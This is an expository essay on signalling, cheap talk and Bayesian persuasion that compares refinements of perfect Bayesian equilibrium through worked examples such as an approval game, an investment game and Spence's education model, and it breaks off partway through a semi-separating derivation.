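# Signalling, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion: equilibrium and beliefs in multi-stage games where actions carry information

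## What is special about games in which one player's moves inform another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Signalling, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion are its main models of how information passes between people who want different things. In each, one player, the sender, has or controls information that another player, the receiver, lacks. The receiver learns only from what the sender does, says or arranges to have disclosed, and then acts. Economists have used these models to study education as evidence of ability, the share of a company that its founder keeps when selling stock to the public, and how salesmen describe products.

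In these games, what a player knows at a given moment depends on what others have done. Control theorists call this signalling, and Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, define it as the dependence of a player's information on the other players' past actions and strategies. Uncertainty alone does not create this dependence. If two firms are unsure about next year's demand and read the same forecast, neither learns anything from watching the other. Strategies matter as well as actions because an observer can interpret a move only with a view of what the mover would have done had the facts been different. For example, an employer learns something about an applicant from a diploma only if less able applicants would have been less likely to earn one.

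### The approval example

In a simple example, a sender wants a receiver to approve something, such as a product or a licence. The state is whether that thing is good or bad. (When the sender knows the state, game theorists also call it the sender's type.) Chance picks the state, with good and bad equally likely. Both players know these odds, which are called the prior because the players hold them before anyone has learned anything.

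| | State is good | State is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver approves | sender 1, receiver +1 | sender 1, receiver −2 |
| Receiver rejects | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 0 |

The sender wants approval in both states. The receiver wants to approve only in the good state, and it loses twice as much from a wrong approval as it gains from a right one. If the receiver thinks the state is good with probability *p*, approving is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2 on average, and rejecting is worth 0. So the receiver approves only if *p* is at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3 it is indifferent, and we assume it approves. At the prior of 1/2, approving would lose half a point on average, so the receiver rejects.

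If no information passes, both players get 0. If the receiver could see the state, it would approve half the time and each player would average 1/2. Both players therefore do better on average with a fully informed receiver, but in the bad state the sender would still prefer a receiver that doesn't know the state and approves.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its model with a courtroom story, the closest published example to the approval example. A prosecutor always wants a conviction, a judge wants to convict only the guilty, and both start with a 30 percent probability of guilt. The judge considers the two possible errors equally bad and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, whereas the threshold in the approval example is 2/3.

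### Why strategies and beliefs come as a pair

Suppose the sender knows the state and its only visible choice is whether to attach a report to its application. The report's cost and whether its contents can be false don't matter yet. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation where it might have to move, including situations that the strategy itself would never lead to. The sender's strategy is the probability *g* of attaching a report when the state is good and the probability *b* of attaching one when it is bad. The receiver's strategy specifies a reply to a report and a reply to no report.

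When a report arrives, the game may stand at "good, with report" or at "bad, with report", and the receiver cannot tell which. A group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart is an information set. The receiver's belief at that information set is a probability for each position in it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives that belief as the share of all reports that come from the good state:

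P(good | report) = ½*g* / (½*g* + ½*b*) = *g* / (*g* + *b*)

If the receiver expects a report always in the good state and a quarter of the time in the bad one, its belief on seeing a report is 1 / 1.25 = 4/5, and it approves. If it expects a report every time in both states, its belief stays at 1/2 and it rejects. The receiver responds differently to the same report because it expects different behaviour from the sender.

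Game theorists call a strategy separating when different states lead to different moves (*g* = 1, *b* = 0), pooling when all states lead to the same move (*g* = *b* = 1), and semi-separating when the moves partly overlap (for example, *g* = 1, *b* = 1/4).

The receiver sees the move but not the strategy behind it. As Tavafoghi and colleagues stress, each player has to work from a prediction of the others' strategies, and the prediction can be wrong. Suppose the receiver expects *b* = 1/4. If the sender instead attached a report every time, the receiver would still believe on seeing one that the state is good with probability 4/5, and would still approve. A sender in the bad state therefore has a reason to attach reports more often than predicted, unless they cost too much, and doing so would make the prediction wrong. An equilibrium needs a prediction that nobody has a reason to depart from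 once everybody acts on it.

Games in which one player's moves inform another are harder to solve than games like chess. When every player sees everything, one can find the best last move and work backwards. When some information is hidden, the last mover's best choice depends on its belief about what it cannot see, that belief depends on the earlier moves it expects, and those moves depend on the reply the sender expects from the last mover. Tavafoghi and colleagues call this a circular dependency and conclude that one must in general determine the strategies and beliefs for the whole game at once.

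A solution therefore specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Bonanno gives the standard definition of an assessment as a strategy for every player together with a belief at every information set. An assessment is an equilibrium if its beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, and if its strategies are sequentially rational. A strategy is sequentially rational if it is optimal from every information set onwards, given the belief held there. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced this second condition in the form now in use. The condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player could gain, judged from the start of the game, by changing its own strategy alone.

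Whether a threat is credible can depend on what the player making it believes about its opponent. In the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Rasmusen (2005) describes a firm that does not know whether a possible competitor is weak or strong. If the competitor enters, sharing the market earns the firm 50, while a price war earns it 0 against a strong competitor and 1 against a weak one. "The competitor stays out, because the firm would fight" is a Nash equilibrium, since the firm never has to carry out its threat. Sequential rationality rules it out because fighting earns at most 1, whatever the firm believes about its competitor. If a price war against a weak competitor earned 60 instead, the firm's best reply would depend on how likely it thought the competitor was to be weak, so we could not judge whether the threat was credible without specifying that belief.

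If the competitor's strategy is to stay out in every case, entry has probability zero, and applying Bayes' rule after entry would mean dividing zero by zero. The same happens in the approval example when *g* and *b* are both 0 and a report arrives anyway. An information set is on-path if the equilibrium strategies reach it with positive probability, and off-path otherwise. Sequential rationality requires a belief at both kinds of information set, but Bayes' rule supplies one only on-path. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium refers to a family of concepts that handle off-path beliefs in different ways, some much more strictly than others.

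### The same case under different rules

We have not yet defined a report, and how much the receiver can learn depends on the definition. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) uses a single framework for several possible definitions. Chance draws a state, the sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver sees the message and makes a decision. The models differ in how much sending a message reduces the sender's payoff and in which messages the sender is free to send.

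In costly signalling, the sender sees the state and then takes an action that affects its own payoff, as a student does by going to college. *Signaling Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes this from cheap talk, where the message affects payoffs only through the receiver's reply. Under cheap talk, the sender in the approval example can say "the state is good" in either state, with no penalty if the claim is false.

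The sender may instead have to commit to a disclosure rule before it knows the state. This rule, called an experiment, gives the probability of each signal the receiver may see in each state. In the courtroom story, the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law then requires the prosecutor to report the full result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the sender cannot distort or conceal that result afterwards. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, contrasts this sender with a player who already knows the state when choosing a signal. Each signal that player sends must be worth sending in the actual state, a condition that does not apply to a committed sender.

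In the approval example, under costly signalling and cheap talk, the numbers *g* and *b* describe what the sender chooses to do once it knows the state. Under commitment, they describe a rule that the sender has fixed in advance and can no longer change, and the receiver has seen this rule.

### When the sender may be silent but may not lie

One remaining set of rules is simple enough to solve straight away. The sender knows the state and may withhold it, but anything it discloses is true, because the receiver can check it or the law punishes false claims heavily enough to deter them. Two 1981 papers established what follows from these rules.

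Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and may print the number, print "at least" some number, or print nothing. Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers assume an unlabelled box holds the average, 50 apples. Then every seller with more than 50 prints a label, and the remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average. Sellers with more than 25 now have the same reason to print one, and this continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. In the same way, "at least six apples" comes to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers only need to ask why a seller would withhold information; they don't need long experience of the seller. If Grossman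 is right, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, at least where disclosing and checking are free.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so any vaguer report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full data would. Because the buyer's opinions come from Bayes' rule, they are also correct on average. If they are never too low, they can't be too high either, so the buyer always ends up with the opinion that the full data would support. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude in equilibrium as "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only when it is unfavourable.

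If silence sometimes won approval in the approval example, a sender in the bad state would always stay silent, because the only alternative is to prove that the state is bad. Even if every sender in the good state also stayed silent, the receiver's belief that the state is good would be at most 1/2 after silence. The receiver needs a belief of 2/3 to approve, so it would reject. Silence therefore never wins approval, and a sender in the good state discloses. The receiver approves exactly when the state is good, which is half the time, and each player's average payoff is 1/2.

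The argument relies partly on sequential rationality. "The receiver rejects everything, and the sender never discloses" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Milgrom notes the same oddity in his sales game, where a buyer may resolve to ignore every report, however precise. Sequential rationality rules out such an equilibrium because it requires the receiver to act sensibly on proof that the state is good. Even if the receiver never expected to see that proof, it must believe the state is good, because the proof itself rules out the bad state. A free, unchecked claim that the state is good does not rule out the bad state.

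The result also depends on the receiver knowing that there is something to disclose. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". According to the literature review in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling is incomplete when disclosure is costly, or when the receiver cannot tell a sender who is hiding something from one who does not know. In the apple example, a seller with three apples won't pay for a label that costs more than the apples are worth. In the approval example, suppose the sender knows the state, and holds proof of it, only four times in five. Silence now comes from every bad case, which is half of all cases, and from the good cases without proof, which are a tenth. The receiver's belief after silence is 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6, so it still rejects. Approval falls from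 50 percent of cases to 40 percent because good products are now rejected when their sellers have no proof.

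## What may a player believe after a move that was not supposed to happen?

If a report arrives in the approval example when the receiver expected none, Bayes' rule gives no probability that the state is good, but the receiver still has to approve or reject.

One way to find a belief is to imagine that senders sometimes attach a report by mistake. If they do so with probability ε in the good state and 3ε in the bad state, the receiver's belief on seeing a report is ε / 4ε = 1/4, however small ε is. Other ratios give other beliefs. No ratio is more correct than the rest, because the sender knows the state and its mistakes may depend on it. In this example every concept in the PBE family therefore lets the receiver believe anything. (Some theorists narrow the choice by asking which type of sender would gain from the surprise, an idea that belongs with costly signalling.)

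The equilibrium concepts differ in slightly larger games, where the player who made the surprising move did not know the state, or other players moved unseen, or play continues after the surprise. Battigalli (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* why theorists have proposed different definitions. Besides Bayes' rule, they wanted players to update in the same way, so that beliefs differ only because information or priors differ, and beliefs about different opponents to be independent. Most of the disagreement below is about independence.

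### Weak PBE and empty threats

Weak PBE requires players to use Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path and, off it, to act optimally given whatever they believe. It is easy to check, and leaving off-path beliefs unrestricted does no harm in a game with one informed sender and one reply, as the report example shows. When the game has one more move, though, it can allow unreasonable equilibria.

Suppose a newcomer chooses whether to enter a market. If it enters, it builds a small or a large plant, and the incumbent, which cannot see the plant, chooses whether to share the market or fight. A newcomer that stays out earns 0. After entry the payoffs are:

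| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent shares | newcomer 3, incumbent 1 | newcomer 1, incumbent −2 |
| Incumbent fights | newcomer −2, incumbent −1 | newcomer −3, incumbent −1 |

A small plant earns the newcomer more than a large one whatever the incumbent does. An incumbent that understands this shares the market, so the newcomer enters and earns 3. But there is also a weak PBE in which the newcomer stays out, though it would build a small plant if it entered. The incumbent would fight entry because it would be certain that the plant was large. Fighting is optimal under that belief (−1 against −2 for sharing), so the newcomer does best to stay out. Weak PBE allows the belief because entry has probability zero and Bayes' rule therefore does not apply.

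The incumbent's belief contradicts the newcomer's strategy. Entry is a surprise, but it is not evidence that the newcomer would then build the wrong plant. This equilibrium also fails subgame perfection, the standard test for empty threats. A subgame is a part of the game, such as everything after entry here, that begins at a point every player can identify and could stand as a game by itself. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Here they do not form one after entry, because fighting is not a best reply to a small plant. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, which orders most of the concepts in this section by strictness, conclude that weak PBE is only slightly more restrictive than Nash equilibrium.

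### Almost PBE

The usual repair is to apply Bayes' rule "whenever possible", but *A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* shows that this phrase is unclear in some games. Almost PBE, which Merotto and Wolitzky credit to the economist George Mailath, gives it one precise meaning. If play starting from any information set, on-path or off-path, and the belief there reaches a later information set with positive probability, the later belief must follow from the earlier one and the strategies by Bayes' rule. A newcomer that has entered knows it has done so and builds a small plant for sure, so the incumbent must believe that the plant is small, and the threat is no longer credible. Every almost PBE is subgame perfect.

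Almost PBE links beliefs at two information sets only when one comes after the other. A simplified version of Merotto and Wolitzky's examples shows the gap this leaves. Everyone expects A to end the game at once, but A could also go left or right. If A does so, B sees which way A went and tosses a fair coin. C then acts after seeing the coin but not A's move. The coin is fair whichever way A went, so C learns nothing about A's move from it. Yet almost PBE allows C to be certain that A went left after heads and right after tails, because neither of C's information sets comes after the other.

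### Conditional probability PBE

Merotto and Wolitzky propose a concept that closes this gap. It uses a conditional probability system, which assigns a probability μ(A | B) to every event A given every non-empty event B, even when B itself has probability zero. For each B, the probabilities must behave normally: B gets probability 1, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. The different B's are tied together by the chain rule. Whenever A lies within B and B lies within C,

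μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C)

If μ(B | C) is positive, we can divide by it and recover Bayes' rule. If it is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and μ(A | B) can be anything, but the belief chosen then constrains later ones. Suppose a player was sure of one outcome, learns that it did not happen, and now gives three other outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the player then learns that the last of these did not happen, the remaining two must get 3/5 and 2/5.

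In a conditional probability PBE, players are sequentially rational and a single conditional probability system, defined over complete plays of the game, generates everyone's beliefs. From any position that the player moving there thinks possible, the system's probabilities for what happens next must also match the equilibrium strategies. In the coin game, C may give any probability to left, say 1/3. Since the coin is fair either way, the chain rule then requires the probability of left to be 1/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails.

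A conditional probability system can also be built from mistakes, usually called trembles. Roger Myerson proved in 1986 that every such system is the limit of ordinary probability distributions that give every outcome a positive chance. One can therefore assume that any outcome is possible, apply Bayes' rule everywhere, and then let the chances of the unexpected outcomes shrink to zero.

Kreps and Wilson had already used trembles to define sequential equilibrium, but they applied them to strategies. Each player takes every action at each information set with at least a tiny probability, so every information set can be reached. As the strategies approach the equilibrium strategies, the beliefs given by Bayes' rule must approach the equilibrium beliefs. Mistakes are independent because a player's strategy randomises separately at each information set. Merotto and Wolitzky show that this independence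 is the only difference between sequential equilibrium and conditional probability PBE, which allows correlated mistakes.

### The investment game

Merotto and Wolitzky illustrate the difference with three firms, A, B and C. Each chooses whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that does not earns 0. Investing alone therefore loses 1/2, investing with one other firm earns 1/2, and investing with both others earns 3/2. A and B choose at the same time. C chooses after seeing B's choice but not A's.

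If B invests, C is sure of at least one partner and earns at least 1/2 by investing, so it invests. B can foresee this, so B invests too, and so does A. If B unexpectedly stays out and C believes with probability *q* that A invested, C's expected profit from investing is *q* × 1/2 − (1 − *q*) × 1/2 = *q* − 1/2. C should invest if *q* is at least 1/2.

In a sequential equilibrium, A stays out by mistake with some small probability α, and B with some small probability β, independently. Given that B stayed out, the probability that A invested is (1 − α)β / β = 1 − α. This goes to 1 as α and β go to 0, so C must still believe that A invested, and C invests.

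In a conditional probability PBE, C may suspect that a common cause kept both A and B from investing. For example, suppose both stay out with probability 3ε, only B stays out with probability ε, and only A stays out with probability ε². Then, after B stays out, the probability that A invested is ε / (4ε) = 1/4. C's expected profit from investing is −1/4, so it stays out. As ε shrinks, the probability that A and B both invest approaches 1, as their strategies require.

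In this game the two concepts predict the same play, because everyone invests and C never faces the unexpected move. The predictions differ if B can profit from C's investment without investing itself. Suppose B earns 2 whenever it stays out and C invests. Then no sequential equilibrium has all three firms investing with certainty, because C would invest even after B stayed out, so B would stay out and earn 2 instead of 3/2. There is a conditional probability PBE in which they all invest with certainty. In it, C would take B's staying out as a sign of trouble and stay out too, leaving B with 0.

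### Checking beliefs with ranks

It is laborious to search for a conditional probability system directly. The investment game has eight complete plays and hence 256 sets of plays, and a system gives a probability for each of 65,280 pairs of sets. Merotto and Wolitzky prove that a simpler test gives the same answer. Attach to each of the game's 15 positions, including the final ones, a rank (0, 1, 2 and so on) and a positive probability. The start has rank 0 and probability 1, and ranks never fall as play goes on. At any position that the player moving there thinks possible, the following must hold:

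- An action that the strategy uses keeps the rank the same and multiplies the probability by the action's own probability.
- An action that the strategy never uses raises the rank.

A player then assigns positive probability only to the lowest-ranked positions in their information set, in proportion to the positions' probabilities. Merotto and Wolitzky interpret the ranks as an ordered list of theories about how people are playing. When something happens that the current theory rules out, the players move to the next theory.

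In the investment game, the position where A invested and B did not must have a rank of at least 1, because B's strategy never leads there. The position where A stayed out must too. But B thinks that position impossible when it moves, so the two rules do not apply there, and the rank need not rise again if B also stays out. We can therefore give rank 1 to both "only B stayed out" and "both stayed out", with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which is the suspicion we built from trembles. Since one departure and two departures can share a rank, a rank does not count mistakes.

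Bonanno (2010) reached a similar idea from the philosophical theory of belief revision in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Players rank all positions by plausibility and give positive probability only to the most plausible ones in their information set. An action that the strategy uses leads to a position as plausible as the one before it.

### No signalling what you don't know

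Conditional probability PBE still allows some odd equilibria. Take the approval example with the prior raised from 1/2 to 4/5, so that the receiver approves if it learns nothing. Suppose the sender does not know the state either and can pay a pointless fee of 1/2 before the receiver decides. In one conditional probability PBE, the sender always pays because, if it did not, the receiver would conclude that the state is bad and reject. Paying earns 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and not paying earns 0. The receiver's conclusion is odd because the sender's choice cannot depend on a state it has never observed.

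The "no signalling what you don't know" condition rules this out. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) introduced it, mainly for games in which everyone sees every action and chance draws each player's type independently. In its general form, it says that if a player takes the same action at two positions it cannot tell apart, the relative likelihood of those positions does not change. The sender's failure to pay therefore cannot move the receiver's belief from 4/5, so the receiver would approve anyway and the sender keeps its money.

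In the investment game, the condition also prevents B's staying out from changing C's view of A, because B did not know what A had done. People who find C's suspicion reasonable will count this against the condition. The condition is also harder to check, since Merotto and Wolitzky know of no method that avoids constructing a conditional probability system.

Under weak PBE, the fee equilibrium depends on how we draw the game. Nobody sees the state before the receiver acts, so we could equally let chance pick it after the receiver's decision. The receiver must then expect the state to be good with probability 4/5, and the fee equilibrium disappears. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, makes this point about a similar example. He considers a solution concept defective if it gives different predictions for strategically equivalent games, and shows that redrawing the game does not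 always solve the problem.

### Strategic independence and sequential equilibrium

The "no signalling what you don't know" condition prevents C from linking B's move to facts that neither of them knows, but not to facts that C knows and B does not. Merotto and Wolitzky change the investment game so that B can stay out, invest a little or invest a lot, and everyone expects A and B to stay out. C sees what A did and whether B invested, but not how much. C could then believe that B invested a lot if A also invested, and a little if A did not, even though B never saw A's choice.

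*Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (Battigalli, 1996) excludes such beliefs by imposing a condition on a conditional probability system over strategies. Roughly, what a player learns about one part of the others' strategies must not change its beliefs about a separate part. Every sequential equilibrium satisfies this condition, and in games with "observable deviators", where players can always tell who departed from the expected play, it is equivalent to Kreps and Wilson's. Watson reports that applied economists have not adopted it because checking it seems to take as much work as finding a suitable sequence of trembles.

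In other games sequential equilibrium is stricter still. *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (Bonanno, 2016) gives an example with two players who each have one expected move and two unexpected ones, L and R for player 1 and *m* and *r* for player 2. The beliefs at three information sets imply that *r* is a likelier mistake than L, that R is a likelier mistake than *m*, and that L and *m* together are likelier than R and *r* together. If mistakes are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the first two comparisons make R and *r* together likelier than L and *m* together, which contradicts the third. Yet the beliefs satisfy two independence conditions that Bonanno states in terms of plausibility.

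An example in Milchtaich's *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) shows how restrictive it can be to assume that players make mistakes independently. Four players each choose left or right, and everyone expects right. A fifth player learns only that exactly two of them chose left. Let *p*₁₂ be the probability that these were players 1 and 2, and so on. Independent mistakes imply that *p*₁₂ × *p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃ × *p*₂₄. The fifth player therefore cannot assign probability 1/2 to players 1 and 2 and 1/2 to players 3 and 4, since the left side would then be 1/4 and the right side 0. Yet if players 1 and 2 were married to each other, and so were 3 and 4, most people would first suspect that one of the couples had chosen left.

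Sequential equilibrium is attractive because one always exists in a finite game and a single construction gives a belief at every information set. But according to Bonanno (2010), Kreps and Wilson called their definition of consistency "not completely intuitive on its own". They argued that each consistent belief could at least be explained by some single conjecture about the others' strategies, but Kreps and Ramey disproved this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987).

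In their example, as Milchtaich presents it, chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and nobody learns the order. In equilibrium players 1 and 3 always quit, so player 2 never moves. To keep them quitting, player 2 must believe, if it gets to move, that player 1 moved first with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Any single conjecture that produces this belief has players 1 and 3 both carrying on with positive probability. The player who moves last might then carry on too, but the test of player 2's reply assumes that this player will quit.

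Sequential equilibrium is also undefined for games with infinitely many actions, such as those where a player can choose any price. Approximating such a game with finite ones can fail, as Myerson and Reny (2020) show in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*. In their example, player 1 picks a number *x* from 0 to 1 without knowing whether the state is 1 (probability 1/4) or 2. Player 2 sees *x* in state 1 and *x*² in state 2, and tries to guess the state. Player 1 wants the guess to be 1. In the infinite game, player 1 gets nothing in any Nash equilibrium. If player 1 must instead choose from a finite list, they can pick the largest number below 1. No number on the list has it as its square, so seeing it proves to player 2 that the state is 1, which no number can do in the original game. Player 1 therefore wins a quarter of the time.

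### Plain consistency

Watson gives these difficulties as reasons why applied economists rarely use sequential equilibrium. They use "PBE" instead, often without saying which version. By his count, of ten articles on senders and designers in the leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, one does not formally define the concept and seven do not analyse the full game.

His own condition, plain consistency, relates a player's beliefs at one information set to those at that player's next one. Suppose the player treats two parts of the others' strategies as independent, and what it learns splits into one fact about each part. The player must then update its beliefs about each part separately, using Bayes' rule wherever it applies, even if the fact about the other part had zero probability under its earlier beliefs.

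In the investment game, C learns that B stayed out but learns nothing about A, so C must still believe that A invested, as in sequential equilibrium. Plain consistency also rules out the pointless fee. In another of Watson's examples, player 2 mixes between three actions, playing two of them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 moves only after an unexpected move by player 1, and learns that player 2 took one of these two actions. Plain consistency requires player 3 to assign them probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, keeping the original ratio, whereas conditional probability PBE allows any belief.

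Plain consistency is looser in another respect. In the coin game, it lets C believe after heads that A played left, and after tails that A played right. C goes from the start of the game straight to one information set or the other, and A's surprise had probability zero at the start, so Bayes' rule gives C no belief about A in either case. Neither concept therefore implies the other. Plain consistency implies subgame perfection and works for infinite games. Watson applies it mainly to games in which the sender chooses a disclosure rule.

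### Agnostic sequential equilibrium

All the concepts so far accept an equilibrium if some permissible belief supports it. Milchtaich objects that this lets theorists choose off-path beliefs much as they choose strategies, but without having to justify them. An equilibrium strategy is justified because no player wants to depart from it, but no similar condition justifies a belief at an information set that nobody reaches.

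Milchtaich requires an action to be optimal under every reasonable belief. For him, a belief is reasonable if it explains the unexpected move without unnecessary departures from the expected strategies. If B unexpectedly stayed out, then B departed, and there is no need to suppose that A did too. Milchtaich proves that a set of strategies meets this requirement exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium under every belief that Kreps and Wilson's trembles could produce.

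The requirement is strict. In the approval example where nobody attaches a report, suppose reports are free and can be false. An unexpected report could then come from a good sender, in which case the receiver should approve, or from a bad one, in which case the receiver should reject. No reply is best under both beliefs, so this is not an agnostic sequential equilibrium. If disclosures must be true, the equilibrium in which good senders disclose and bad ones stay silent meets the requirement, because only a good sender can prove that the state is good.

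Some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, staying out is player 1's best choice whatever player 2 plans to do. Yet no such equilibrium exists, because player 2's best reply to entry depends on which of two unseen moves player 1 made. Milchtaich therefore leaves player 2's reply unspecified and accepts any set of strategies in which player 1 stays out.

The first six concepts in the table are ordered from loosest to strictest, and each allows everything the next one allows. Plain PBE is outside this order because it is neither stricter nor looser than conditional probability PBE.

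| Concept | Condition on beliefs after a surprise | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | None | Only play that is optimal under no belief |
| Almost PBE | Bayes' rule from each information set to later ones that play can reach | The incumbent's threat to fight |
| Conditional probability PBE | One conditional probability system generates all beliefs | Also different beliefs after heads and tails |
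| PBE with no signalling what you don't know | A move cannot change beliefs about facts its mover has not observed | Also the pointless fee, and C's suspicion of a shared cause |
| PBE with strategic independence | Learning about one part of the strategies does not change beliefs about a separate part | Also C's linking the size of B's investment to A's choice |
| Sequential equilibrium | Beliefs are limits of those from small independent mistakes | Also Bonanno's three conflicting comparisons |
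| Plain PBE | A player updates independent parts separately, with Bayes' rule wherever it works for one part | The threat, the fee and the shared cause, but not different beliefs after heads and tails |
| Agnostic sequential equilibrium | Strategies form a sequential equilibrium under every belief from independent mistakes | Also any off-path reply that is best only under some of those beliefs |

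### Should mistakes be independent?

The case for independence is that players in these games choose separately. If A's and B's mistakes are correlated, something outside the game must connect them, and a theorist who thinks this matters can add it to the model. Suppose that with probability 1/100 a shock that C cannot see prevents both A and B from investing. B's staying out is then on the equilibrium path, so C infers by Bayes' rule that the shock has struck and that A is out too. C therefore stays out under every equilibrium concept, including sequential equilibrium.

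I think this argument helps the other side more. The result is the same if the shock has a probability of one in a million. In the version where B can profit from C's investment, it is then a sequential equilibrium for all three firms to invest unless the shock strikes, and it stops being one only when the probability is exactly zero. Sequential equilibrium therefore assumes that C is absolutely certain there is no common shock, even after seeing something it thought could not happen. Merotto and Wolitzky do not make this calculation, but they defend correlated mistakes on similar grounds: a surprised player may suspect communication or shocks that the model leaves out. Milchtaich's preference for the simplest explanation does not resolve the disagreement, because he counts departures, and one shock that stops two firms is a single cause.

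Even if C thinks that a shock hit A and B, conditional probability PBE requires C to be sure that everyone who has yet to move will behave as planned. The story about shocks does not justify this requirement. Merotto and Wolitzky point out that an earlier concept, by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, lets shocks affect future play too, but is so permissive that it does not even imply subgame perfection. Allowing correlation in the past but not in the future is therefore a compromise that keeps conditional probability PBE useful.

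How plausible correlation is also depends on what the mistake is supposed to be correlated with. Two firms in the same industry share suppliers, customers and news, so it is easy to imagine why both would stay out. It is much harder to see how a sender's failure to pay a fee could be connected to a state that chance has drawn and the sender has never seen, unless the receiver suspects that the sender has seen it. Conditional probability PBE treats the two cases alike, and so does the "no signalling what you don't know" condition, which forbids correlation in both.

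## When does a costly action reveal what the sender knows?

Employers learn little from applicants who say they are able, because less able applicants can say the same. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it costs able people less than others.

In Spence's example an applicant's productivity is 1 or 2, and only the applicant knows which. Education of level *e* costs the low type *e* and the high type *e*/2, counting time and effort as well as money, and doesn't change productivity. The employer pays a wage equal to the productivity it expects, as it would have to if rivals were bidding for the same person. Suppose it expects 2 from anyone with at least level *e* and 1 from everyone else. Applicants then choose either 0 or exactly *e*, since any other level adds cost without raising the wage.

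- The low type earns 1 without education and 2 − *e* with it, so it doesn't study if *e* is at least 1.
- The high type earns 1 without education and 2 − *e*/2 with it, so it studies if *e* is at most 2.

Any required level from 1 to 2 therefore separates the types, and the employer's expectations turn out to be right. If education cost both types the same, both would make the same choice. The general condition, called single crossing, is that if a lower type would accept a costlier signal in return for a better reply, a higher type would strictly want to. A difference in cost does not always separate the types, though. If the only course on offer had level 3, it would cost even the high type 1.5 for a gain of 1, so nobody would take it.

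Among the separating equilibria, a required level of 2 sorts applicants no better than a level of 1 and wastes more. If half of all applicants are low types and nobody can signal, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the low type earns 1 and the high type earns at most 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 after the cost of signalling, so nobody gains. High types can gain only if they are a minority. If they make up a quarter of applicants, the wage without signalling is 1.25, and a required level of 1 leaves them with 1.5.

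There are also pooling equilibria, in which the employer learns nothing from education. If the employer ignores education and pays everyone 1.5, nobody studies. If it pays 1.5 to people with level 1/2 and 1 to people with less, it is an equilibrium for everybody to study to level 1/2, because the low type nets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 by studying and 1 by not studying, while the high type does better by studying. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information.

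He also showed that two visibly different groups can settle into different equilibria. Suppose that men and women have the same abilities and the same education costs, but employers require education level 1.1 of men and 1.9 of women. Net of education costs, an able man earns 1.45 and an able woman 1.05. Employers have no reason to change either requirement, since in their experience the educated workers in both groups are productive and the uneducated are not.

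All these equilibria survive because employers learn only from the people they hire. If nobody chooses an education level, employers get no evidence that could correct their beliefs about it. Such beliefs are called off-path beliefs.

### A costly claim in the approval example

Suppose the sender in the approval example knows the state and can either claim "good" or stay silent. A true claim costs 0.2, and a false one costs more, perhaps because the sender has to doctor the evidence. Approval is still worth 1 to the sender in both states.

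Suppose approval is worth 1 to the sender and a false claim lowers the sender's payoff by 1.2. Making a false claim would then leave the sender with 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 even if the receiver approved. A separating equilibrium therefore exists in which the sender claims "good" only when that is true, and the receiver approves after a claim and rejects after silence. No sender incurs the penalty in this equilibrium because no sender makes a false claim.

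If a false claim costs only 0.8, full separation breaks down, because a bad-state sender would gain 0.2 from a claim that the receiver believed. The sender can't always claim in the bad state either. The receiver would then believe after a claim that the state is good with probability only 1/2, so it would reject, and the bad-state sender would lose 0.8. In the semi-separating equilibrium, the sender always claims in the good state and claims with probability *b* in the bad state, and the receiver approves a claim with probability *r*.

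- The receiver will randomise only if it is indifferent, so its belief 1/(1 + *b*) must equal 2/3. This gives *b* = 1/2.
- The bad-state sender will randomise only if claiming earns the same as silence, so *r* − 0.8 = 0. This gives *r* = 0.8.

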